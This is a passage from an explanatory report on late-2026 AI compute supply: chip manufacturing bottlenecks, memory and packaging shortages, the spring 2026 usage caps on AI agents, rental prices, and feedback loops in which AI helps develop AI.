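If the whole 13-fold fall in cost came from needing less chip time, OpenAI's December 2025 chips could support about 165 million workers a year later, instead of 13 million. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, they could support about 65 million to 130 million. These are upper limits, because part of the fall comes from better chips, which a fixed stock doesn't include, and part may come from companies accepting lower profits. Benchmark questions are also shorter and tidier than an agent's work, in which reading a long context can take more chip time than writing the answer.

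The extra agents would have only the older model's abilities. Developers tend to use much of the saved computing power for more capable systems, which are often larger. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters and its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion, according to Quilici and colleagues. A more capable model may also work for longer and use more tokens, so the number of agents running on frontier models can stay flat or fall while the number with last year's abilities multiplies.

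Some evidence suggests that agents' progress doesn't come simply from spending more on each task. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, recalculated time horizons counting only successes that cost less than a set fraction of what a person would charge. Under every cap it tried, the horizon kept doubling about every three months. Agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, as Redwood Research acknowledges, so the typical long task could cost more than these results suggest.

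Agents were already much cheaper than people for the work they could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long debugging task would cost $50 to $100 if a software engineer did it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 did. For a job like the shop's discount code, which an older model can handle, more agents can run as the cost falls. For work that only the newest models can do, such as parts of AI research, the number of agents depends much more on how many chips the models' developers can get.

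## The supply chain behind AI chips

Factory output limits how many chips developers can get, and each chip depends on many companies before it can run an agent. One example is Nvidia's Blackwell processor, which is used in GB200 racks. Nvidia designs it in California, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of its parts with the help of Dutch machines. The finished processor also needs a server, a building and electricity.

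### Design

Nvidia designs its processors, but other companies manufacture them. Its chips provide more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to the spring 2026 Hindustan Times article *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. A new processor takes years to design, but factories can reuse a finished design any number of times, so design doesn't directly limit how many chips exist.

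Buyers also have more choice at this stage than at most later ones. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with help from Broadcom, and Amazon designs its Trainium chips with help from Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. But these chips come from many of the same factories as Nvidia's, so a customer who switches to another designer often still has to wait for the same factories. Amazon's chief executive said in April that Trainium2 was nearly sold out and that customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which is due in 2027.

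### Lithography and wafer fabrication

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. For the finest layers, it needs ASML's machines, which print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

ASML plans to make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026), planned increases of 30% a year would bring this to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML said in October that even these increases would not meet demand. Customers wait more than a year for delivery, according to cash.ch's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an*, and the first phase of ASML's second Dutch site will not be finished until 2029.

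Only ASML sells EUV machines, and the quickest alternative to buying a new one is to upgrade an existing one to process more wafers. ASML sells these upgrades. A new model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. Older lithography machines can also make fairly fine patterns by printing a layer several times, but this is slower and produces more faulty chips.

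TSMC's most advanced fabs, which use these machines, were already running at full capacity in the spring, and a new one takes two to three years to build. TSMC has nearly 20 fab projects under way, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). One in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should begin mass production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan in the first half of 2028. Most of the extra wafers that TSMC can sell before 2029 will therefore come from fabs it has already planned or started.

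AI companies can get more wafers faster by diverting them from other uses than by waiting for new fabs. The four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest went into phones and computers. AI companies could in principle double their share by outbidding phone makers. They may have to pay more, as TSMC is reportedly considering charging customers up to 25% extra for some capacity beyond their original allocation.

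Hardware suppliers have been slower to invest than their customers. According to the Hindustan Times article, five cloud companies have tripled their combined capital spending since 2024 to more than $750 billion a year, while about 50 hardware makers have raised theirs by only half and will spend less than a third as much as the cloud companies. The suppliers fear being left with idle factories if demand falls. TSMC's capital spending has dropped from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third, partly because its sales have grown so fast. It still planned to spend 34% more in 2026 than in 2025, and its caution seems to be easing. By July, it expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated.

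### High-bandwidth memory

TSMC makes the processor's two main dies, and a memory company makes its eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack consists of layers of DRAM, the type of memory also used in phones and laptops. Only SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron make HBM in quantity. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024.

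By late 2026, memory was probably the tightest stage of the supply chain. *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that the company considers its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" for the next three years. Samsung has reportedly signed contracts for most of its memory capacity from 2027 to 2029 (Krishna, *Samsung's Memory Chip Production Capacity Is Reportedly Booked Until 2029*). The chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, expects HBM and AI servers to absorb about 70% of DRAM capacity in 2027 (鲍, *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份*, 2026). Phone and computer makers will have to share what remains.

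SK hynix (2026) reports in its results that long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Calling that capacity "sold out" also relies on orders still under discussion. SK hynix says that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, but buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need, and sellers benefit when supply seems scarce. Changes in what customers will accept are more convincing evidence of a shortage. Some, reportedly including Nvidia, are switching from 12-layer stacks to eight-layer ones so that they can build more processors from a limited supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

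Shorter stacks are the main substitute for now, though a processor with less memory can serve fewer agents with long contexts at once. Newer memory chips hold more data per layer, which makes up for a good part of the loss. Software can help too. In March, Google announced TurboQuant, an algorithm meant to reduce AI models' memory needs. The ordinary DRAM that operators use for idle KV caches comes from the same three companies and is also scarce.

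A new memory fab takes at least two years to build, according to 이 in *SK하이닉스, 'AI 고점론' 실적으로 깼다*. SK hynix plans to bring its new M15X fab to full capacity by the end of 2026 and to begin full operation of the first phase of a larger Yongin site in 2027. But it will install equipment in stages, as demand justifies, and it expects the shortage to last through 2030. New competitors look unlikely. In November, TSMC pushed back on a report that it might start making advanced memory, according to Hsiao (2026) in *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia*.

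### Packaging and testing

Advanced packaging joins processor dies and memory stacks in one unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the parts sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains. TSMC essentially controls the supply of CoWoS.

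Outside estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity, which is measured in wafers a month, vary. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives over 130,000 for 2026 and 200,000 for 2027. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese site's summary of supply-chain reports, has the highest forecast, 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. It also puts capacity at just over 30,000 in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025. Even the lowest estimate for 2026 is about three times the 2024 figure.

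That may still be too little. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects TSMC's customers to need an average of 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity grew steadily from 130,000 to 227,000 over the year, it would average about 179,000, nearly meeting that demand. If it grew steadily from 106,000 to 200,000, it would average 153,000, a shortfall of 15%.

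TSMC therefore has little room for delay, and delays are likely. Packaging equipment used to take three to six months to arrive and now takes as long as eight, according to Tom's Hardware. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, puts the wait at seven to nine months at least, and found in July that TSMC had still not chosen suppliers for its orders. TSMC has reportedly stopped bargaining for equipment discounts, which suggests that it cares more about delivery dates than price.

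Each finished package then has to pass a series of increasingly long tests. A Blackwell processor reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper. The next generation, Rubin, may take up to seven times as long. To test the same number of processors, a plant would need several times as many machines, although each new processor does far more work than a Hopper chip.

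TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) argues that the packaging shortage eased in the first half of 2026. However, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Capacity can grow quickly and still fall short if demand grows as fast. TSMC was also reportedly considering raising its CoWoS prices by 10% to 20% in the autumn, though it had not confirmed this. A seller with spare capacity would be unlikely to plan such a large increase.

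Packaging has more possible substitutes than EUV machines or HBM. DIGITIMES expects ASE, a Taiwanese company, and its American rival Amkor to handle 5.5 times as much CoWoS-like work in 2027 as in 2026. Much of this will be for server CPUs, which leaves more of TSMC's capacity for AI chips. Intel offers another method, EMIB, which Amazon is expected to use for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google for a TPU in the first half of 2028. Switching can be slow because designers have to choose the packaging long before production starts. DIGITIMES still expects TSMC to package about 86% of high-end AI processors in 2027.

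### Why the slowest stage sets output

A processor without memory or packaging is useless, so extra output at one stage can't make up for a shortage at another. The number of finished processors is the smallest of the numbers that the separate stages can support:

output = min(dies, memory, packaging, testing)

Suppose a fab makes 4,000 wafers a month and gets 50 good dies from each. Those 200,000 dies are enough for 100,000 processors with two dies each. Memory makers supply 960,000 stacks, enough for 120,000 processors with eight stacks each. The packaging plant is running at its full capacity of 100,000 processors, and the testers can handle 130,000. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with real ones.

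| Thousands of processors a month | Dies | Memory | Packaging | Testing | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 120 | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| After doubling wafer output | 200 | 120 | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| After also doubling packaging | 200 | 120 | 200 | 130 | 120 |

Doubling the number of wafers would produce 200,000 spare dies a month but no more finished processors. Doubling packaging capacity as well would raise output by only 20%, because memory would then become the limit. To finish 200,000 processors, the companies would have to expand all four stages, and they couldn't reach that output until the slowest expansion was complete.

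The main bottleneck in AI chip production shifted between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI finds that it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. It also estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only 12% of advanced logic dies, and concludes that packaging and memory limited production that year. The conclusion is probably right, but the percentages alone don't establish it. CoWoS and HBM are used mostly for AI chips, so the AI share would be high even if half the capacity stood idle. The figures are better evidence that AI companies had almost no other buyers left to outbid for these parts, whereas they could still outbid phone makers for wafers. Wafers have since become harder to get. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that advanced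 wafers and packaging were both in short supply by July 2026.

### Servers, buildings and electricity

After testing, an assembler mounts the processor on a board with CPUs, networking and cooling equipment, and fits the boards into a rack. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn do much of this work. Reports of shortages concern parts, such as CPUs, much more often than assembly lines, which are easier to set up than a fab. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that systems for running agents need one CPU for every AI chip, while systems for chatbots need one for every 12.

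The rack then goes to a data centre. Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, less time than the fabs that supply their chips, according to figures from the research firm Sightline Climate summarised by AllMind AI. But they also need transformers and a connection to the electricity grid, and both are scarce. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power on site.

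Forecasts of data centre delays in the United States vary widely. Sightline Climate found that developers planned to open 12 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 but had only a third of that under construction, and that about half the planned capacity could be delayed or cancelled (Futurism, 2026). Construction typically takes at least a year, so a project that had not started by spring would almost certainly miss December. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes the claim and argues that analysts should check the filings for each site. Some delay is normal. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

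Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reported that by August 2026, most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Residents worry about electricity bills in particular. FXBG Advance's *AI Data Centers* cites a count in which voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3.

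So far these votes and pauses have held back little computing power. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that SemiAnalysis checked the planned data centres in areas with a moratorium and found only three likely to be late, accounting for about 2.3 of 21 gigawatts. Most of the bans came too late or did not cover the relevant site or permit. However, SemiAnalysis left out a pause in Texas, and moratoriums are only one form of opposition. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports a separate count in which local opposition of all kinds blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Bans could also matter more later, since they mainly affect projects that do not yet have permits.

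SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of data centres to come online in 2027, 20 times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. In the spring, one of the firm's analysts said that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres then under construction. If that is still true, connecting a data centre to the grid sooner would often leave it without enough chips. Where the grid is full, however, the chips may be available before the power to run them.

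### Who ends up with the chips

Most finished chips go to a few very large buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them to build leading models. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five developers had the use of in December 2025:

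| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Nearly all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Nearly all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly SpaceX's |

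The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. DeepMind's range is especially wide because Google also uses its chips for other products and rents them to customers, and outsiders can't see how it divides them. All the figures are also nearly a year old, and OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Renting lets them grow without building data centres, but it makes them dependent on competitors. Google, for example, develops its own models, but Anthropic said in April that Google would invest $40 billion to help Anthropic meet its need for computing power. Anthropic also announced a $100 billion deal with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, with nearly one gigawatt due by the end of 2026. SpaceX now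 rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

This could change if the developers buy their own hardware. Epoch AI notes that both companies are reportedly interested, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. But cloud providers and other large buyers have already reserved much of the memory for the next few years, and some have paid deposits to do so. A company without a reservation may be unable to buy it at any reasonable price.

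### Dependence on Taiwan and South Korea

Most of the scarce stages are in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC makes most of its advanced wafers and does most of its packaging in Taiwan, and two of the three makers of HBM are based in South Korea. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. South Korea is still formally at war with North Korea.

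Most AI chips combine processors made by TSMC in Taiwan with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in South Korea, so a long shutdown in either place would halt most production worldwide, even if factories in the other were undamaged. Micron could not make enough HBM to replace the supply from both Korean companies.

A shutdown would stop growth in the number of agents, though those already at work could continue because installed chips would keep running. If capacity would otherwise have tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, developers would end a one-year halt with a third of the capacity they had expected. The shortfall would continue for some time afterwards, because damaged fabs take years to replace.

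Several companies are trying to spread production more widely. TSMC is building in Arizona and considering a role in Terafab, a giant chip factory that Elon Musk plans in Texas. TSMC's chief executive insists that TSMC would have to run any fab it used there, but Musk has offered only to sublet part of the site. Terafab is unlikely to produce anything before 2028, and its output then would probably be a fraction of what Musk has promised. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, will make interposers for TSMC in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Production will increase from the first half of 2028. SK hynix has been preparing a packaging plant in Indiana, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Wiwynn is investing more in server assembly in the United States and Malaysia.

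Some of these steps reduce dependence on one company more than on one place. A designer who moves packaging from TSMC to ASE has a second supplier, but much of ASE's work is also in Taiwan. An Arizona fab gives little protection if its dies have to cross the Pacific for packaging, or if the memory has to come from Korea. To survive the loss of Taiwan, a supply chain would need wafers, memory, packaging and testing elsewhere, all on a large scale.

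ASML's sales suggest that this is a long way off. In the third quarter of 2026, 32% of its equipment revenue came from Taiwan and 31% from South Korea, compared with 13% from the United States. Chipmakers use these machines for many years, so today's deliveries will affect where chips are made well into the 2030s.

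## How shortages of computing power reach agents

When AI companies can't get enough chips, their customers face usage caps, larger bills and outages. In spring 2026 all three appeared within a few weeks, and many people in the industry blamed agents.

### Demand against supply

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises about threefold a year, doubling roughly every eight months. In the short term, capacity can grow closer to 4.1-fold a year while memory speed remains the main limit, particularly for requests with long contexts, such as coding work. Even then, the ratio would rise about 2.4-fold a year.

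When a shortage begins also depends on the starting levels of supply and demand, which are very uncertain. Epoch AI put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, and estimated that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks could supply 6 billion when each request has 25,000 input tokens. With that supply alone, a shortage would begin in four or five months at the higher demand figure and in just over three years at the lower one. The world also has many other AI chips, so the real dates could be later.

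Epoch AI built the demand range from reports about two companies. Some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens each per day. Epoch AI applied both figures to the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily. The top of the range therefore assumes that all these engineers spend up to a limit set by one very rich company, while the bottom assumes that they use AI as heavily as Meta's staff. The range leaves out people who aren't programmers.

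The tenfold growth rate has different problems. It comes from counts of tokens processed by Google and by all providers together, which mix input with output and small models with large ones. A search summary from a small model takes far less chip time than the same number of tokens from a coding agent. The counts also include only tokens that providers had enough chips to process. If that total grew tenfold while capacity at a fixed model size grew 3.4-fold, providers must have made up the difference with smaller models, better software, reused caches or chips that had been idle. However, the counts exclude every request that a customer gave up on because of a usage cap.

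Better efficiency can ease a shortage or make it worse. Suppose an improvement halves the chip time needed to repair a web shop's checkout. If owners order the same number of repairs, total chip time falls by half. If lower prices lead them to order three times as many, it rises by 50%. The second outcome is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in the 19th century. Epoch AI expects both effects and doesn't estimate which is larger.

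### The spring 2026 shortage

Use of AI grew quickly over the winter. OpenAI's API went from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. That is a rate of roughly sevenfold a year. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* lists many of the limits that providers introduced in response:

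| Company | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, a coding tool | March | Daily and weekly quotas replaced credits |
| Anthropic | Late March | Tighter limits from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, and temporarily double usage at quieter times |
| OpenAI | Early April | Business users of Codex began paying by the token instead of by the message |
| GitHub | April 10 | New caps on its Copilot coding assistant |

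On April 20, GitHub went further and stopped accepting new subscriptions for its coding agent, as Hindustan Times reported.

Anthropic also had frequent outages. Its API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, so it was down for about 23 hours. The 99.99% that software companies usually promise would allow 13 minutes. Retool, a software company, moved its agent from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to an OpenAI model because of the interruptions. An outage can do more damage when it interrupts an unattended agent than when it interrupts a chatbot, because the agent may stop halfway through a batch of refunds without anyone noticing. However, a shortage of chips may not have caused every outage. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between December and April, and growth that fast can also cause software to fail.

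OpenAI announced in March that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, in part to free computing power for coding and business products, a decision that benefited agents. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was also giving up other projects because it lacked computing power.

By early April, renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier, according to the data provider Ornn. Part of this increase may have been a recovery from an earlier drop. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article that also uses Ornn's data, reports that the price of a B200, a Blackwell chip, had at one point fallen about 23% below its January level. If the $2.75 price was that low point, Blackwell chips cost only about 14% more in April than in January.

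Prices understated the shortage, because many customers couldn't rent chips at all. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that providers had run out of every type of AI chip for on-demand rental (by the hour, with no contract). When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, about half had none. Providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed, so availability is often the better sign of demand. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the overall H100 price stays near $2.80 an hour from January to March, although on-demand H100s were sold out from February. The price of one-year H100 contracts did rise, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March.

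It is harder to say how much of this was due to agents. SemiAnalysis calls teams of agents the most visible source of demand, but it also names image and video generation. Server makers had also raised their prices when memory became expensive, which led some operators to delay new data centre equipment. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells price data, so it has some interest in a dramatic market, though its account fits the limits that providers announced. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz noticed that major model releases since September 2025 came before or during jumps in B200 prices. This is weak evidence of a link. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* finds that a new model comes out every 41 days, so almost any jump in prices will have a release close by.

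### The shortage of ordinary processors

The ordinary processors (CPUs) that run agents' tools had also become harder to get by the summer. In May, executives at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told engineers to save as much computing capacity as possible, including CPUs, for customers. One engineer described waiting days for servers that used to take hours, according to *Agentic AI新趋势*, 董's Chinese summary of an August report by The Information. Teams also had to cut their use by deadlines later in the year.

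Outside customers noticed the shortage much less. AWS said it could meet the needs of the vast majority of its users, and a consultant who helps companies use AWS had seen no shortage of CPUs that customers had reserved under contract. But AWS's spot servers, which it sells at a deep discount and can take back at two minutes' notice, had become difficult to get in large numbers. Spot servers suit jobs like having 200 agents test 200 versions of a program overnight, so the shortage probably affected large, cheap batches of agent work before it affected a single agent repairing a web shop.

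The chipmakers' evidence that agents caused the shortage is less convincing. Intel's chief executive said in April that systems running AI models used one CPU for every four AI chips, and in July its finance chief put the ratio close to one to one. Installed hardware can't change that much in three months, so the two were probably describing different things, such as existing systems and new orders. Intel also has an interest in the claim because it sells CPUs. The AWS report is better evidence because it describes what engineers experienced, but it also mentions other causes, including shortages of memory and of space in data centres.

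### Which agents lose out first

The new limits most affected long runs and parallel agents. When OpenAI charged business users of Codex by the message, a request to repair the discount code could cost the same whether it led to one answer or 100 rounds of tool calls. The median round in SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions had 88,000 input tokens. At that size, 100 rounds would use 8.8 million, though most would come from the cache. Charging by the token makes the customer pay for the extra rounds. OpenAI also adjusted its cheaper Plus plan to suit many short sessions spread over the week instead of a few intensive ones. Ten agents in parallel exhaust a shared quota about ten times as fast as one, and GitHub cited high concurrency as a reason for its caps.

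These changes are well documented, but their effect on autonomy is inferred. A user who reaches a cap might give the agent shorter tasks, pay more, switch to another provider or wait. Anthropic's peak-hour limits could even encourage unattended work. They covered only 30 of the week's 168 hours, so a user could avoid them by letting the agent work overnight, which is harder for someone who wants to approve each step.

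So far there is little sign of AI work moving to nights and weekends. Ramp, a company that provides payment cards to businesses, compared its customers' token use with their card spending. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while its share of card transactions was 6.5%. Agents working continuously would do about 14% of their work on Sundays. Ramp concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. This is reasonable, but the data can't distinguish supervised work from an agent working alone for six hours on a Tuesday. Sunday's share could also have fallen because ordinary office use grew faster than agent use, so the decline doesn't show that autonomous work shrank.

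Routine work is moving to smaller and cheaper models. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says businesses can get a lot done with a fairly cheap model and that the heaviest users of AI are slowing their spending fastest. Galaxy reports that open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 27% to 75%. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the shift is probably smaller elsewhere.

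Cost alone is enough to explain the switch to open-weight models. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users to smaller ones. Everyday work did move, but Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid for tokens fell 41% between March and September. Customers switching to cheaper models could lower that average even if the largest models became more expensive. But Phillips describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes a general rise in the largest models' prices unlikely.

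Large buyers with long contracts had the most protection. SemiAnalysis found that AI developers dominated rentals of four to five years, often taking 24,000 chips or more at once. They also renewed contracts for older H100s and H200s, which kept those chips away from smaller customers. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some businesses paid more than the current rate to secure future chips. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* describes the same pressure on small companies in India, where rental prices rose 20% to 70% in a year and always-on agents pushed up monthly bills even as tokens got cheaper.

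A small company can therefore be short of computing power while a developer with a large contract still has plenty. However, a buyer with a long contract has to keep paying even if it needs fewer chips than it expected.

### Chips that nobody was using

Even during the shortage, some companies had chips they weren't using. Internal documents indicated that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had used less than half the capacity of its Colossus data centre the year before, according to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*. SpaceX, which now runs that business, rents computing power to Anthropic for a reported $3.1 billion a month and to Google for $800 million. Spare capacity on this scale can relieve other companies' shortages, but only after its owner decides to rent it out.

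*Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) gives a much higher figure for businesses in general. It is an opinion article, and percentages like this depend heavily on what counts as idle. A chip that serves customers all day but runs far below its rated speed may count as mostly idle by one measure and fully occupied by another. Many company-owned chips are also in small, private installations that an outside developer couldn't easily use.

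On December 3, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI startups were quietly trying to offload computing capacity they had rented. According to McKay's (2026) summary of the brokers' accounts in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, one broker described a well-known startup that was reselling computing power even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. The Information also found that companies were hurrying to sell off chips and that multi-year rental prices had fallen considerably.

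The resales alone don't prove there is a glut. In April, at the height of the shortage, SemiAnalysis saw renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them because high prices made this profitable. Brokers' anecdotes also can't show how many chips are involved. The fall in contract prices is stronger evidence that supply has caught up in at least part of the market.

Growth in customers' spending has slowed as well. Ramp's customers spent 42% more on tokens in July than in June, but spending then grew only 1.5% across August and September, while the number of tokens kept rising. Nvidia said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). At those lower prices, customers have to use about two and a half times as many tokens to spend the same amount. Flat spending is therefore bad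 for providers that have to pay for chips, but it doesn't mean that agents need less chip time.

### Prices and availability in early December 2026

Nvidia's H200 chips still cost 160% more to rent in October than in January, its B200s 120% more and its H100s 35% more, according to Ornn data cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Nvidia said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of its older Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate. Nvidia benefits when its chips seem to hold their value, but Ornn's figures also show higher rents.

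IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall that SemiAnalysis had seen for many of these contracts. The fall reverses only part of the B300's earlier price rise, which Nvidia had put at more than 60% since the chip's introduction.

SpaceX has made larger cuts, lowering its rate for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic has reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which SpaceX is offering to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below Ornn's H200 price of $6.53. Even SpaceX's reduced Blackwell rate is more than double the $4.08 that Ornn recorded in April, but the two prices may not be for the same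 service. Rental prices vary with the chip's generation, the provider, the type of service and the contract, according to S&P Global Energy.

Musk says that prices are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and rising for large groups with fast networks. If so, the lower prices should help agents more than they help the training of new models, because a single rack can run a large model, while the largest training runs need many thousands of well-connected chips. But chips for running models aren't plentiful either. In the same exchange, Musk said SpaceX "desperately" wanted to rent capacity to run its Grok models, and would consider only GB300 systems that were already online and secure.

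Most agent users don't rent chips themselves. The web shop's owner probably pays less per token than in spring, but a subscription gives less certainty than a chip contract. Ornn pointed out in September that providers can reset the usage allowances in their subscriptions, and an owner who goes over the allowance pays the listed price per token.

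## Whether scarce computing power slows AI that improves AI

AI developers use agents to help build their next models. If each generation of agents helps them build the next one faster, progress could speed up even while chips are scarce. This is often called recursive self-improvement, although some people use the term for any AI that helps its developers and others only for AI that designs its successor without human help.

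### Three loops with different delays

In the fastest feedback loop, agents improve AI software. They write training code, run experiments and look for ways to do the same calculations with less computing power, and the resulting model is better at this work than the last one. Each round may take only a month or two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

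Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But a large gain in one part of the work may do little for the whole. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the training by about 1%, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code by spring 2026, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

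In the second loop, agents design better chips, which then run better agents. Google has also used AlphaEvolve in hardware design. This loop is much slower, because agents may shorten the design work but every new processor still has to be fabricated, packaged and tested.

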